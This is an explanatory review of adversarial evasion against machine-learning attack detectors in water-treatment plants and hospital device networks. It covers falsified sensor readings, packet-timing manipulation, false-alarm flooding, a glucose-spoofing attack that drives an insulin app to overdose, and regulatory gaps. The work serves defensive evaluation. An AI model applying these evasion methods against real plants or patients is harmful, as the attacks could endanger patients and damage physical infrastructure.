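By contrast, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, found that even a white-box attacker could evade their autoencoder-type detectors only by giving up the intended physical effect. They concluded that neural networks trained on data that obeys physical laws deserve more trust than networks trained on less constrained data.

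Evasion is much harder when the attacker alters readings that both the controller and the detector receive. Suppose that a controller closes a tank's inlet valve when the level reaches 80 cm, and that the tank overflows at 100 cm. To cause an overflow, the attacker has to keep the reported level below 80 cm while water continues to flow in. The detector then receives readings that show an open valve, a steady inflow and a level that has stopped rising, which is abnormal. If the attacker instead reports a level that rises as it should, the readings look normal, but the controller closes the valve and the tank doesn't overflow.

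In the experiments of Erba and colleagues, the attacker doesn't face this conflict. They intercept and alter data after it leaves the controllers and before it reaches the supervisory system that feeds the detector. Something else causes the physical damage, such as a false command to a valve, and the altered readings only have to hide it. The two results are therefore compatible. A detector is harder to evade when it receives exactly the data the controller acts on and the attacker can cause damage only through that data.

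Real attackers don't always work within this limit. Kravchik and Shabtai describe how Stuxnet, the malware that damaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran, sent malicious commands to the equipment while replaying normal readings to the supervisory system. A plant can make this harder by taking the detector's data directly from the sensor wiring, but that costs more than connecting the detector to the existing supervisory software.

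Another objection is that the test was too weak. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) notes that an autoencoder study, whose description matches this one, weakened the attacker of Erba and colleagues to demonstrate robustness. The attacker is weaker, because it has to deceive the controller and the detector with the same numbers. Whether it is unrealistic depends on how the plant is wired and which equipment an intruder can reach, so a certificate based on this result would need to specify both.

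### Fourteen detectors and a 1% change

Ghosh and colleagues used their FEVA-ICS framework in 2026 to test 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Their main attack, CorrShift, queries the detector with altered readings, records which ones the detector flags, and keeps the alteration that causes the most errors. It is designed to make the detector both miss attacks and raise false alarms on normal readings.

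Recall fell to zero or 0.01% for ten of the 14 detectors. The table shows eight of the 14. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, the published recall, and the share of attack readings in each dataset.

| Detector | Data | Recall before | Recall under attack | Accuracy under attack | Normal readings flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 97.8% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
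| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One-class SVM | SWaT | 68.9% | 0% | 12.4% | about 86% |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 85.0% | 0% | 50.2% | about 43% |
| SVM | SWaT | 85.1% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Neural network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 85.4% | 98.5% | 67.4% | about 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 55.2% | 37.1% | 3.8% | about 100% |
| Decision tree trained on altered data | BATADAL | 59.2% | 37.1% | 26.3% | about 75% |

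The SVM failed under attack by raising constant false alarms, although Ghosh and colleagues name it as one of only two detectors that kept some robustness. Its accuracy and precision were both 12.14%, and about 12% of the readings in SWaT belong to attacks. A detector that flags every reading would get exactly these scores, with a recall of 100%. Operators would soon have switched such a detector off.

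The neural network with a smoothing filter is a better candidate. It still separated attacks from normal readings to some extent, but the share of normal readings it flagged rose from about 0.5% to 37%. At one reading a second, that would be about 32,000 flagged readings a day. The decision tree's score is also less impressive than it looks. Before the evasion attack, only 11.8% of its alarms were correct, which is little better than choosing readings at random, since about 10% of the readings in BATADAL belong to attacks.

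An accuracy of exactly zero is even more surprising. It means the detector passed every attack reading and flagged every normal one, in a dataset of about 450,000 readings. No attacker would want to do both at once, because an alarm that sounded all day and stopped when the attack began would help operators notice the attack. The score combines two separate attacks, and a certifier would want a result for each. Other researchers should also reproduce a result this extreme, which the public code allows them to do.

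The collapse depended on querying the detector, and in a real control room those queries could alert the staff. When the researchers prepared attacks on a substitute model instead, the random forest's recall fell only from 97.8% to about 71%.

Altered readings prepared for one detector often fooled another. In one of four pairings, however, the success rate was only 12.14%, which Ghosh and colleagues treat as a failure to transfer from a detector that reads sequences to one that reads single moments. That figure is again the share of attack readings in SWaT, and it is the rate expected if the second detector labelled everything normal and missed every attack. The attack may therefore have succeeded completely.

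### Whether a plausible reading is a possible one

CorrShift can shift each sensor's reading by up to 1% of the sensor's range. It applies the same shift to 60 successive SWaT readings, or one minute of data, and leaves on–off actuators unchanged. To keep the result plausible, it shifts two sensors in the same direction if their readings have tended to rise and fall together, and in opposite directions if one has tended to rise when the other fell.

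But correlation is a poor substitute for a physical model. A tank's level depends on all the water that has flowed in and out, so the level and the current inflow may hardly be correlated even though a strict law connects them. Conversely, two sensors may be closely correlated only because the plant usually runs the parts they monitor at the same time. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the physical system, because they lacked a detailed description of its dynamics.

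Suppose a tank has a base of 1.5 square metres, a level sensor with a range of 100 cm and an inlet that supplies at most 2.5 cubic metres an hour. Shifting the level reading up by 1% of the sensor's range adds 1 cm. If this happens within one second, the tank seems to have gained 15 litres, although the inlet can deliver only about 0.7 litres in that time. A simple check of volume against flow would catch the jump if the level sensor's noise were well below 1 cm. The shift then stays constant for the rest of the minute, causing no further jumps, but another may occur when the attack changes direction for the next minute.

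The same balance would have trouble detecting a small change in the flow meter reading. One per cent of 2.5 cubic metres an hour is 0.025 cubic metres an hour, which changes the expected level by less than 0.03 cm in a minute but by about 17 cm in ten hours. Adding up the errors over several hours can therefore make obvious a change that is too small for any check to detect in one minute. The FEVA-ICS attack was never tested against such a cumulative check.

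The threat model also does not match the data. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts readings between the sensors and the controllers, so the controllers would act on the altered values. Their experiments alter recorded readings, so the pumps and valves cannot respond to the changes. A 1% change might make no difference to a controller, or it might make a pump start a few seconds early and alter every later reading, and recorded data cannot show which would happen. The results are good evidence that these models have fragile decision boundaries, but weaker evidence that someone could hide an attack on a running plant.

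### Attacks on industrial network traffic

Other detectors in a plant inspect messages instead of the physical process, so physical laws don't directly constrain the attacker. Two studies from 2026 show how an attacker can use these messages to mislead the detectors without querying them.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied detectors that divide traffic into two-second windows and calculate features, such as the number of packets, for each window. Their "phantom state" attack changes only the packets' arrival times, not their contents, so that some packets fall into a neighbouring window and distort the features the detector uses.

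Results for three models, tested on 14 categories of attack from two datasets, depended heavily on the category. With timing changes of up to one second, the evasion attack hid 85–96% of the windows that the models had previously detected in one kind of slow denial-of-service traffic. For ransomware in the other dataset, it hid 41% from a neural network but only about 6% from two tree-based models. In several other categories, including port scans and password guessing, it hid about 1% or less.

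Some of the highest success rates should be discounted because the researchers count the attack as successful when it empties a window completely, leaving the detector no record to classify. The packets still arrive in another window, where the detector may flag them. The detectors also used only five features, all based on packet counts, sizes and timing, so a detector that read the contents of industrial commands might be much less affected. Still, the study shows that a certificate limiting changes to each packet's contents would miss a simple kind of manipulation.

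In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) made detectors raise false alarms by sending valid, harmless sensor messages in an unusual format from a device assumed to be under an intruder's control. Four published detectors, which had made no errors on ordinary messages of this type, classified between 80.19% and 100% of the unusual ones as attacks. They estimated that, over a day, the false alarms would increase the average wait before security staff investigated a genuine alert from 9.49 to 11.41 hours.

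The detectors had learned from one network's traffic, but the researchers recorded the test messages on a different one, a small laboratory network of two machines. Some of the errors may therefore come from the change of network rather than the unusual format. A test with ordinary messages from the same two machines would show how many. Retraining on the unusual messages removed most of the false alarms but made the detectors much worse at recognising several real kinds of attack. A certificate that covered only missed attacks would not protect a plant against this method of causing false alarms, even though the resulting delay can help an intruder just as much.

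### What the recordings leave out

Nearly all the results on process detectors come from three water systems, and two of those are small testbeds on the same campus. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) compared the attacks in SWaT, WADI and a third public dataset, HAI, by measuring five patterns in the readings: steady drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition and the switching of actuators. WADI's attacks are mostly repetitive, HAI's mostly drift or oscillate, and SWaT's often freeze the readings. A detector that does well on one of these datasets may never have been tested on the kinds of attack most common in another.

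They also trained a random forest on SWaT, first to tell attacks from normal operation and then to name the pattern too. Its macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, fell from 85.44% on the first task to 37.84% on the second. Naming a pattern is harder than detecting an attack, so the drop doesn't mean that the model missed more attacks. The labels also came from simple rules, which two of the researchers checked by eye on only 60 windows. But an evasion test that reports one average over all attacks could easily hide a pattern the detector always misses.

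According to Erba and colleagues, the public BATADAL attack data already contain readings that the organisers had concealed by hand. They therefore reran the simulation without the concealment. Ghosh and colleagues used the public data, which may partly explain why their four BATADAL detectors caught only 51–63% of attack readings even before evasion. The existing concealment also makes their before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

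### Limiting the harm an undetected attacker can do

A plant owner may care more about how much damage an attacker can do unnoticed than about whether the attacker can evade the detector. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed judging detectors by comparing how far an undetected attacker can push the process in a given time with the average time between false alarms. The calculation assumes that the attacker does as much damage as possible without triggering an alarm, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks.

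In a simple example, an attacker controls a tank's level sensor but cannot reach its flow meters. Once a minute, a model predicts the new level by adding the net inflow to the last reported level. The residual r is the reported level minus this prediction. If the first report was correct and the model is accurate, the gap between the reported and true levels is the sum of the residuals since then.

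A detector with a fixed threshold checks each residual separately. If the alarm sounds only when a residual exceeds 0.5 cm, an attacker can add an error of 0.5 cm every minute without triggering it. After 60 minutes, the reported level differs from the true level by 30 cm.

A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, remembers earlier errors. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes at each step k:

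S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + |r_k| − b)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b is subtracted at every step so that ordinary noise doesn't build up into a false alarm. Since each step raises S by at least |r| − b, an attacker who avoids the alarm for n steps must satisfy

|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ| ≤ τ + nb

With τ = 2 cm and b = 0.05 cm, the hidden error after 60 steps is at most 2 + 60 × 0.05 = 5 cm, whatever readings the attacker chooses. An attacker who added 0.5 cm a minute would set off the alarm at the fifth step, when the gap was only 2.5 cm. Urbina and colleagues found that tests with this kind of memory generally limited hidden attackers better than tests of single readings did.

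This proof concerns the attacker's effect on the tank, so it does not require defining a small change to the detector's input. It is also easy to relate to safety. Suppose the tank has 20 cm of spare height, the attacker can raise the true level by 0.5 cm a minute, and staff need 20 minutes to respond to an alarm. The water can rise about 5 cm before the alarm and another 10 cm before staff stop it, so the tank does not overflow. With the fixed threshold, it would overflow after 40 minutes without any alarm.

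The limit still grows with time. After 600 minutes the cumulative test allows a hidden error of 32 cm, so the operator needs an occasional independent check, such as a float switch or a manual measurement. The allowance b also has to be larger than the average residual during normal operation. If a noisy sensor forced b up to 0.2 cm, the limit after 60 minutes would be 14 cm instead of 5 cm. A fair comparison of two alarm rules therefore sets both to the same false-alarm rate on the plant's own data.

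The guarantee assumes that the process model is correct. If a worn pump or a leak adds 0.05 cm a minute to the model's error, the possible gap after an hour rises from 5 cm to 8 cm. Tanks are among the simplest parts of a plant to model, while chemical reactors are much harder. Murguia and Ruths (2018), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, extended this kind of calculation to linear systems with several interacting variables by finding an outer limit on the states a hidden attacker could cause. Such limits can be too loose to be useful, and real processes are often only roughly linear.

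The other assumption is that there are some sensors the attacker can't alter. If the attacker also controls the flow meters, the reported flows can match any false level, every residual is zero, and the calculation gives no limit. Erba and colleagues point out that fully authenticated sensor signals would prevent their concealment attack too, but that authentication would burden normal operation. Many old devices can't support it. A plant might only need to protect a few well-chosen sensors, whereas a robustness certificate for the learned model usually covers small changes to any sensor. But the earlier audit of SWaT's invariants showed that stages without meters may have no trustworthy measurement to protect.

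A learned detector can't simply replace the process model in this calculation. Its predictions may depend on the same false readings it is meant to check, in which case a small residual is weak evidence of the tank's true state. An operator could use a learned model if its maximum prediction error were known under all relevant conditions, but establishing that is nearly as difficult as proving the model robust. It seems more sensible to use the physical calculation to limit serious harm where a good process model exists, and the learned detector to look for intrusions elsewhere.

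### A trial that would settle the question

Erba and colleagues disagree with Kravchik and Shabtai, and recorded data can't resolve the dispute because the answer depends on how the controllers react. A trial would need running equipment, with its rule checkers and safety devices in place, and attackers who had no part in building the detector. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a precedent, an event at which independent teams designed and launched attacks on SWaT while a process detector called Water Defense monitored the plant. The event tested ordinary attacks on the process more than deliberate evasion of a learned model.

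The new trial should vary where the attackers can alter data. In some runs they would change readings before they reach both the controller and the detector. In others they would send commands to the equipment and change only what the detector receives. The organisers would also vary how many sensors the attackers control, and repeat each attack without concealment to check that the detector would otherwise have caught it.

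An attack should count as successful only if it reaches a physical limit agreed in advance, such as a level 10 cm above the normal maximum, before any alarm. The organisers could choose a limit well short of real damage and use separate instruments the attackers can't reach to check whether it was reached. They would count whole attacks instead of time steps, and run the detector for several weeks beforehand to learn its false-alarm rate at the threshold used in the test. If 60 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would be below about 5% with 95% confidence, though attempts by the same team are rarely independent.

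If attackers failed when the controller received the same false readings as the detector but succeeded when it didn't, a certifier would have good reason to examine the detector's wiring before its model. If they succeeded in both cases, the physical process would protect learned detectors much less than Kravchik and Shabtai found. Running the cumulative test alongside the learned detector would show whether the test's calculated limit also held. The trial would have to be repeated on power grids and in chemical works, because their processes are faster or harder to model than a water plant's.

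## What is known about medical-device networks

Researchers have tried evasion on running water-treatment equipment, but their hospital studies have mostly used recordings from small test networks and patient records into which they inserted false readings. Most of their findings are about particular models, and very few are about working wards.

### How a ward differs from a plant

A hospital collects devices from many makers over many years. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while each maker decides how long to support the software. Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026), in *DSTAN-Med*, cite an FBI figure that 53% of networked medical devices have at least one known critical vulnerability. Many devices are also too small to run ordinary security software. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026) puts a typical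 device's working memory at 64 to 512 megabytes and its power use at a few milliwatts. (IoMT stands for Internet of Medical Things, the usual name for connected medical devices.)

Clinical network traffic varies with patients' conditions and care. A scanner sends nothing for an hour and then a large batch of images, and a monitor sends more alarms as its patient gets worse. A detector trained on traffic from ordinary weeks may therefore be most likely to raise false alarms during an emergency, when losing a device would do the most harm.

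The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) studied a system that recommends insulin doses. They prioritized avoiding missed attacks because a missed attack could kill, while a false alarm mainly makes the system unavailable. That priority suits a glucose sensor, since the patient can take another reading, but is much less suitable for a network detector that automatically disconnects devices. Hasan and colleagues also consider an attacker who deliberately triggers alarms until staff stop trusting them.

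### Three places to put a detector

A manufacturer can build a detector into the device. The detector can then monitor the device's own software and commands, but it has to fit in the available memory, and normally only the manufacturer can update it.

A detector on the hospital's network may detect a pump contacting an unfamiliar server. But if an intruder changes a heart rate from 150 to 80 inside a correctly formed message, the traffic may still look normal.

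A third kind of detector monitors the patient's readings, as a process detector monitors a plant's. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which a sensor sends readings to a phone, the phone passes them to a remote server, and a detector there checks them before a second model predicts the patient's condition. This detector could detect the false heart rate, but not malware that leaves the readings unchanged.

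### Near-perfect scores on small networks

Much of the research on network detectors for hospitals uses two datasets, WUSTL-EHMS-2020 and CICIoMT2024. WUSTL-EHMS-2020 comes from a testbed at Washington University in St. Louis. According to *An Improved Mutual Information Feature Selection Technique for Intrusion Detection Systems*, the testbed consisted of one board with four sensors, a laptop to relay the readings, another as the server, and machines for the attacker and the detector. *A Comprehensive Survey on Intrusion Detection Systems for Healthcare 5.0* reports 16,318 records, each with 35 traffic features and 8 patient readings. About 12.5% of the records are attacks, all of which either intercept data or change it in transit. CICIoMT2024 is broader, with 40 devices and 18 kinds of attack, according to *Securing Healthcare with Deep Learning* (2024).

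Detectors score very well on this data. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) describes one that reached 99.9% accuracy on WUSTL-EHMS-2020. But a detector that flagged nothing would be about 87.5% accurate on that dataset, and there is reason to think some of the remaining gain is spurious. *Enhancing Cybersecurity in Healthcare* explains that a record in WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is labelled an attack if it involves the attacker's hardware address. A model that receives this address can learn the label directly from it.

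*MSCA-Net* removed such addresses before training, along with near-identical CICIoMT2024 flows that could otherwise have appeared in both the training and test data. Few developers document precautions like these. *Leakage-free evaluation of task-aware Nyström sampling for IoMT intrusion detection* found no study of WUSTL-EHMS-2020 that fully documented keeping the test data separate while preparing the model. With strict separation, its own scores were markedly lower. It also mentions a detector that reached about 99.85% accuracy in some settings but an F1 of only 83.08% on slow denial-of-service attacks.

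These problems also affect evasion tests. If a model relies on the attacker's address, altering packet sizes will barely change its decisions, so it will look robust until the attacker uses another machine.

### Evasion tests on hospital traffic

Very few researchers have tested evasion on medical network data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a systematic review, cites a single study of defences tested on CICIoMT2024 and on traffic from an intensive care unit (ICU) dataset.

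Al-Fawa'reh, Kaosar and Abu-Khalaf (2026), in *M4D*, tested a defence for decision-tree-based detectors on the same two datasets. They report that it kept accuracy above 90% under five kinds of evasion attack and outperformed six other defences. The result is encouraging, but accuracy counts benign traffic as well as attacks, so the change in recall cannot be calculated from it. If attacks made up an eighth of the test records, as they do in WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a detector could miss four in five attacks and still be 90% accurate.

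*Enhancing Healthcare Security* (Al-Fawa'reh and Kaosar, 2026) tests a defence for small devices against white-box and black-box attacks and reports only minimal losses. The attacks include PGD, which produced mostly impossible records in the earlier work on denial-of-service detectors. A hospital would therefore need to know whether a low attack success rate means that the defence is strong or only that it recognises impossible traffic.

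*Hybrid deep learning-enabled framework for enhancing security, data integrity, and operational performance* reports the AUC of a neural network detector for healthcare devices under three manipulations. The AUC was 0.91 under FGSM (a single-step gradient attack), 0.87 when old data was replayed and 0.89 under random noise. At an AUC of 0.87, the detector still ranked 13% of pairs of attack and normal samples in the wrong order, although the paper calls the replay attacks "entirely neutralized".

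Random noise did more damage to the detector than a gradient attack that was allowed to make larger changes. Since a gradient attack chooses the direction of each change to mislead the model, this suggests that the attack was weak rather than that the detector was strong.

### Results from other connected devices

Research on general Internet-of-Things (IoT) networks, which connect devices such as cameras and thermostats, fills some of the gap. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) assume an outside attacker who never sees the detector and prepares attacks on a substitute model. The attacker can directly change only a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes the attacker sends, not what the other machine sends back. Other features, such as the packet rate, depend on those three. The researchers report successful evasion within these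 limits on two general IoT datasets.

This attacker is much more realistic than one who can alter any number, but still has an advantage. Debicha and colleagues gave half of each dataset to the attacker and half to the defender, so the attacker's substitute model learned from the same network as the defender's model. An outsider who builds an imitation of a hospital ward would have to guess which devices it contains, which software versions they run and how the staff use them.

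Limits on the attacker can help the defender less than expected. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), also about general IoT traffic, found that requiring altered examples to have valid values left far fewer ways to evade a detector and defeated most existing attack methods. But the examples that remained valid were often more damaging, particularly when prepared on a substitute model.

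For industrial IoT networks, *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* cites a neural network whose accuracy fell from 98.11% to between 36% and 54% under three gradient-based attacks. These figures are not estimates for hospitals, but they show that a detector can score 98% or 99% on unaltered traffic and still resist evasion very poorly.

### Attacks on patient readings

More evidence exists on detectors that monitor the patient. In a 2025 paper, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a system for people with type 1 diabetes, using records from 12 patients. The attacker breaks into the Bluetooth link and raises the glucose readings, so that a neural network predicts high glucose and the app recommends too much insulin. The attacker can read the patient's other data but not change it.

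For the patients with the highest success rates, the attack changed up to 100% of normal glucose predictions to high ones during fasting and 97.9% after meals. For others, it changed only 67.4% and 44.2%. These rates measure success against the model that predicts glucose, not the detector that guards it. A model that receives high readings will predict high glucose, so the attack depends more on unauthenticated readings than on a weakness in the model.

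*ROAST* extended the work to three datasets and five detectors:

| Dataset | Patients | Reading altered | Range of false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 12 people with type 1 diabetes | Glucose | 125–499 mg/dL fasting, 180–499 after a meal |
| MIMIC | Intensive care and emergency | Pacemaker rate | 150–200 beats a minute |
| PhysioNet CinC | Intensive care | Heart rate | 120–140 beats a minute |

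The altered readings are the only attacks in the data, so recall under evasion can't be compared with recall before it. Averaged over all datasets, detectors and attacks, ordinary training gave a recall of 0.65 for the patients who were easier to attack. Elnawawy and colleagues raised this to 0.71 by training only on the patients who were harder to attack, with some altered readings added. Against PGD, however, their method had an average recall of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for detectors trained on altered readings from all patients.

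A recall of 0.65 is worse than it sounds because, for four of the five detectors, Elnawawy and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that half of the training readings would exceed it. A detector trained only on benign readings would therefore flag about half of similar benign readings. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so the patient would get about 144 false alarms a day.

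Results also differed widely from the average. The fifth detector, MAD-GAN, learns how several readings normally vary together. It detected every altered glucose reading in the 2025 paper, and almost all of its alarms were correct in the 2026 white-box tests.

None of these attackers tried to evade the detector. "White-box" here means that the attacker knew the prediction model, and Elnawawy and colleagues state that no attack took the detector's score into account. They expect that an attacker who did could lower recall, particularly for neural network detectors such as MAD-GAN. MAD-GAN's perfect result therefore shows that it recognises false readings not designed to evade it, but is not evidence that it resists evasion.

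Some of the false values were also easy to spot. In MIMIC, the highest recorded pacemaker rate was 130, and every false rate was at least 150. A rule that flagged any rate above 140 would have caught every false rate with no false alarms on that data. A learned detector should have to outperform such a rule before anyone considers certifying it.

### Whether the body limits an attacker

Physiology links some medical signals, much as a tank's level depends on its inflow and outflow. Each heartbeat normally appears in the electrocardiogram, the arterial pressure and the pulse oximeter signal. If an attacker falsifies only the electrocardiogram, the other two signals will show a different pulse, so comparing all three can reveal the attack. This comparison can raise false alarms because some abnormal heartbeats produce no pulse, and it fails if the attacker controls the gateway that carries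 all three signals.

Most other relationships are looser. Suppose a patient's glucose can change by at most 4 mg/dL a minute. A simple rule would then catch a jump from 100 to 180 between two readings five minutes apart, because it is impossible. But an attacker who raises the false readings gradually can cover the same distance in 20 minutes without breaking the rule. *ROAST* limits the range of each value but not how fast it changes, so some of its false readings may have formed impossible sequences even if each reading was plausible.

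The cumulative test described for water tanks, which limits the hidden error after n steps to τ + nb, would give only a loose limit for glucose. The allowance b has to exceed the model's ordinary error, and the glucose model that Elnawawy and colleagues used had an average error of 12.8 mg/dL when predicting half an hour ahead. With b = 15 and τ = 30, the limit after two hours, or four steps, is

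30 + 4 × 15 = 90 mg/dL

That is enough to make a healthy reading of 90 look like 180, and Elnawawy and colleagues count glucose above 180 as high after a meal. A better model of the patient would tighten the limit, but food, exercise, stress and illness all affect glucose, and the system has no record of meals unless the patient enters them. A finger-prick test is the equivalent of a float switch, because the attacker cannot alter it through the sensor's Bluetooth link.

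Patients also differ from one another far more than tanks do. One of the 12 people with diabetes often had glucose above 130 mg/dL without any attack, and a detector trained on everyone's data missed many of the false readings in that person's record. By one statistical test, outliers made up an average of 12% of the benign readings in OhioT1DM and 37% of those from one intensive-care patient in PhysioNet CinC. Very sick patients have the most abnormal readings, so an attacker may find it easiest to hide false readings in their records.

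Physiological limits can help the attacker if developers use them carelessly. Hasan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the normal range of each reading from published references and stays inside it. Their detector includes a filter that, according to their introduction, cancels alarms about readings within established ranges. The filter raised precision by 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points with almost no loss of recall. But if it works as described, it cancels the alarms that their assumed attacker would cause. Recall may have barely fallen because many of the false readings they inserted were outside the ranges.

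Physiology therefore seems to limit an attacker less than conservation laws do in a tank, except where several sensors measure the same heartbeat. This conclusion rests mostly on reasoning, because no one has reported a test in which attackers tried to evade a detector of this kind while keeping rates of change and the links between signals physiologically plausible.

### What US law asks of manufacturers

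Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to companies that ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "cyber device". This is a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The company must do three main things:

- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates
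- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components

Section 524B does not mention anomaly detection, so Hasan and colleagues overstate the FDA's rules when they write that these have made it a requirement. The June 2025 edition of the FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices detect and log security events, but the guidance is not binding, and a device can log events without a learned model. It also recommends penetration testing and a report from the manufacturer on who did the tests, how long they took and what methods they used. This would give a reviewer some of the information needed to grade an attack. The guidance sets no minimum recall and no pass mark for evasion.

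The FDA comes closest to the subject in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft lists evasion, poisoning and model theft among the threats to such software. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they address the threats that apply, but lets them choose the attacks and the acceptable failure rate.

To allow for retraining, a manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan under section 515C of the same Act. According to FDA guidance on AI software, the plan should specify the intended changes to the model, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer could include an evasion test for each retrained model in the plan and promise not to release any model that fails. The FDA does not specifically require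 this, but this approach would suit a learned detector much better than a certificate for one fixed version.

Section 524B and the two sets of guidance apply only if the product is a medical device, which under US law means roughly that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body. A detector inside an infusion pump is part of a device. One that checks glucose readings before they influence an insulin dose very probably is too. A hospital's general network detector is not a device, so the requirements and guidance don't cover it. That appears to hold even if the detector can disconnect a patient monitor, because its purpose is still network security.

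The security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient data and regularly review records of system activity. Hospitals can do both without testing whether an intruder could evade their detectors.

### The same detector in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a medical device by the manufacturer's intended purpose. Its preamble states that general-purpose software is not a medical device merely because a hospital uses it. A hospital's network detector is therefore normally outside the regulation, and falls under the Cyber Resilience Act if a company sells it.

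The regulation requires medical-device manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to tell users what network and security measures the device needs to run as intended. A manufacturer could therefore rely on the hospital to monitor the network around an old pump. The pump's safety would then depend partly on a detector that nobody had examined under medical-device law.

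The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist evasion where appropriate, so it could cover a learned monitor of patient readings but leave out the intrusion detector on the hospital's network.

### A trial that would not endanger patients

Hasan and colleagues explain that no public dataset of patient readings contains labelled real attacks of this kind, because such attacks are crimes and staging them on equipment in clinical use would put patients at risk. Researchers could avoid that risk by dividing a trial into two parts.

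The first part would take place in a simulation ward of the kind hospitals use to train staff. It would use real pumps, monitors and gateways from several makers, including some old models, connected to machines that reproduce signals recorded from patients. As in the trial proposed for water plants, independent teams would run each attack with and without concealment. Some teams would control one wireless sensor and others the gateway. An attack would succeed if it caused a wrong dose or silenced an alarm before anyone intervened. Nurses should take part, since a nurse who looks at the patient may notice what the detector misses.

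In the second part, the same detectors would run on a real hospital's network and record what they would have blocked, without blocking anything, to measure false alarms during actual emergencies. This would have to last a long time, because even if a detector recorded no wrongful disconnections in 30 days at a hospital with 1,000 devices, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days (at 95% confidence, assuming independent errors). A second hospital should then repeat the measurement with the same model and threshold, because a detector that has learned one hospital's devices and routines may raise many more false alarms in another.

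## How much effort evasion takes, and whether that effort is stable

Trials like those proposed for plants and hospital wards would show whether a skilled team can evade a detector. A certificate would also have to include how much effort the team needed, and buyers would have to trust that the next attacker will need about as much.

Researchers seldom measure how much effort evasion takes. All 53 studies of attacks on tabular data that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed report how often the attack worked. Only 18 deal with the time, computing or queries it required, and 24 never mention any of these. Those that measure effort do so in different ways, such as average running time, number of queries, or successes within an hour. Only one study measured success by the money a bank lost.

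### Knowledge of the model

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) compares 17 earlier studies of network detectors. Seven gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, known as white-box access. The other ten claimed black-box conditions, but Ennaji and colleagues judged that four of them assumed more knowledge than an outsider would have, and none explained how the attacker would gather information about the detector. They consider white-box attacks very unlikely in practice, since even the companies that buy detectors often don't fully know how they work.

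Hiding a detector's workings from customers does little to protect it, as Skylight Cyber showed with its copy of CylancePROTECT. If the vendor trains one model for everyone, as makers of malware scanners usually do, each buyer gets the same model and can test it in private as often as they like. If the plant trains the model on its own data, anyone else who buys the product gets the feature-extraction software and the general design, but not the trained values.

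When a detector is trained on a plant's own data, an attacker without the trained model can partly make up for it with recordings of normal operation, as Erba and colleagues did on the WADI water testbed. The effort of evasion then depends on how hard the plant's records are to copy, rather than on the price of the product. The operator can make copying somewhat harder by restricting access to the database of past readings and to any training data that leaves the site.

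### Queries in a closed plant

Many black-box attacks work by trial and error. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) presents a search designed to attack fraud detectors and similar models. The search calls the model thousands of times for each altered example but still takes only seconds. It assumes that the attacker can submit any input and get a score back.

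A detector inside a plant has no such service for outsiders. The intruder has to send real traffic or alter real readings, then work out how the detector reacted. The network might cut the connection, an alarm might appear on a screen the intruder can read, or staff might start to investigate. The table shows how long 5,000 queries would take, with illustrative times for each case.

| How the attacker learns the result | Time per query | Time for 5,000 queries |
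|---|---|---|
| From a private copy of the model | 1 millisecond | 5 seconds |
| From a blocked connection | 10 seconds | 14 hours |
| From an alarm on one-minute windows of readings | 1 minute | 3.5 days |
| From the reactions of staff | 1 hour | 7 months |

Each query on a live network may also expose the intruder. If each query has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading staff to the intruder, the chance of remaining unnoticed is about 73% after 320 queries, the number the winners of the phishing contest needed. It falls to 37% after 1,000 queries and to less than 1% after 5,000. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and a control room that receives thousands of false alarms a day might notice a much smaller share of queries.

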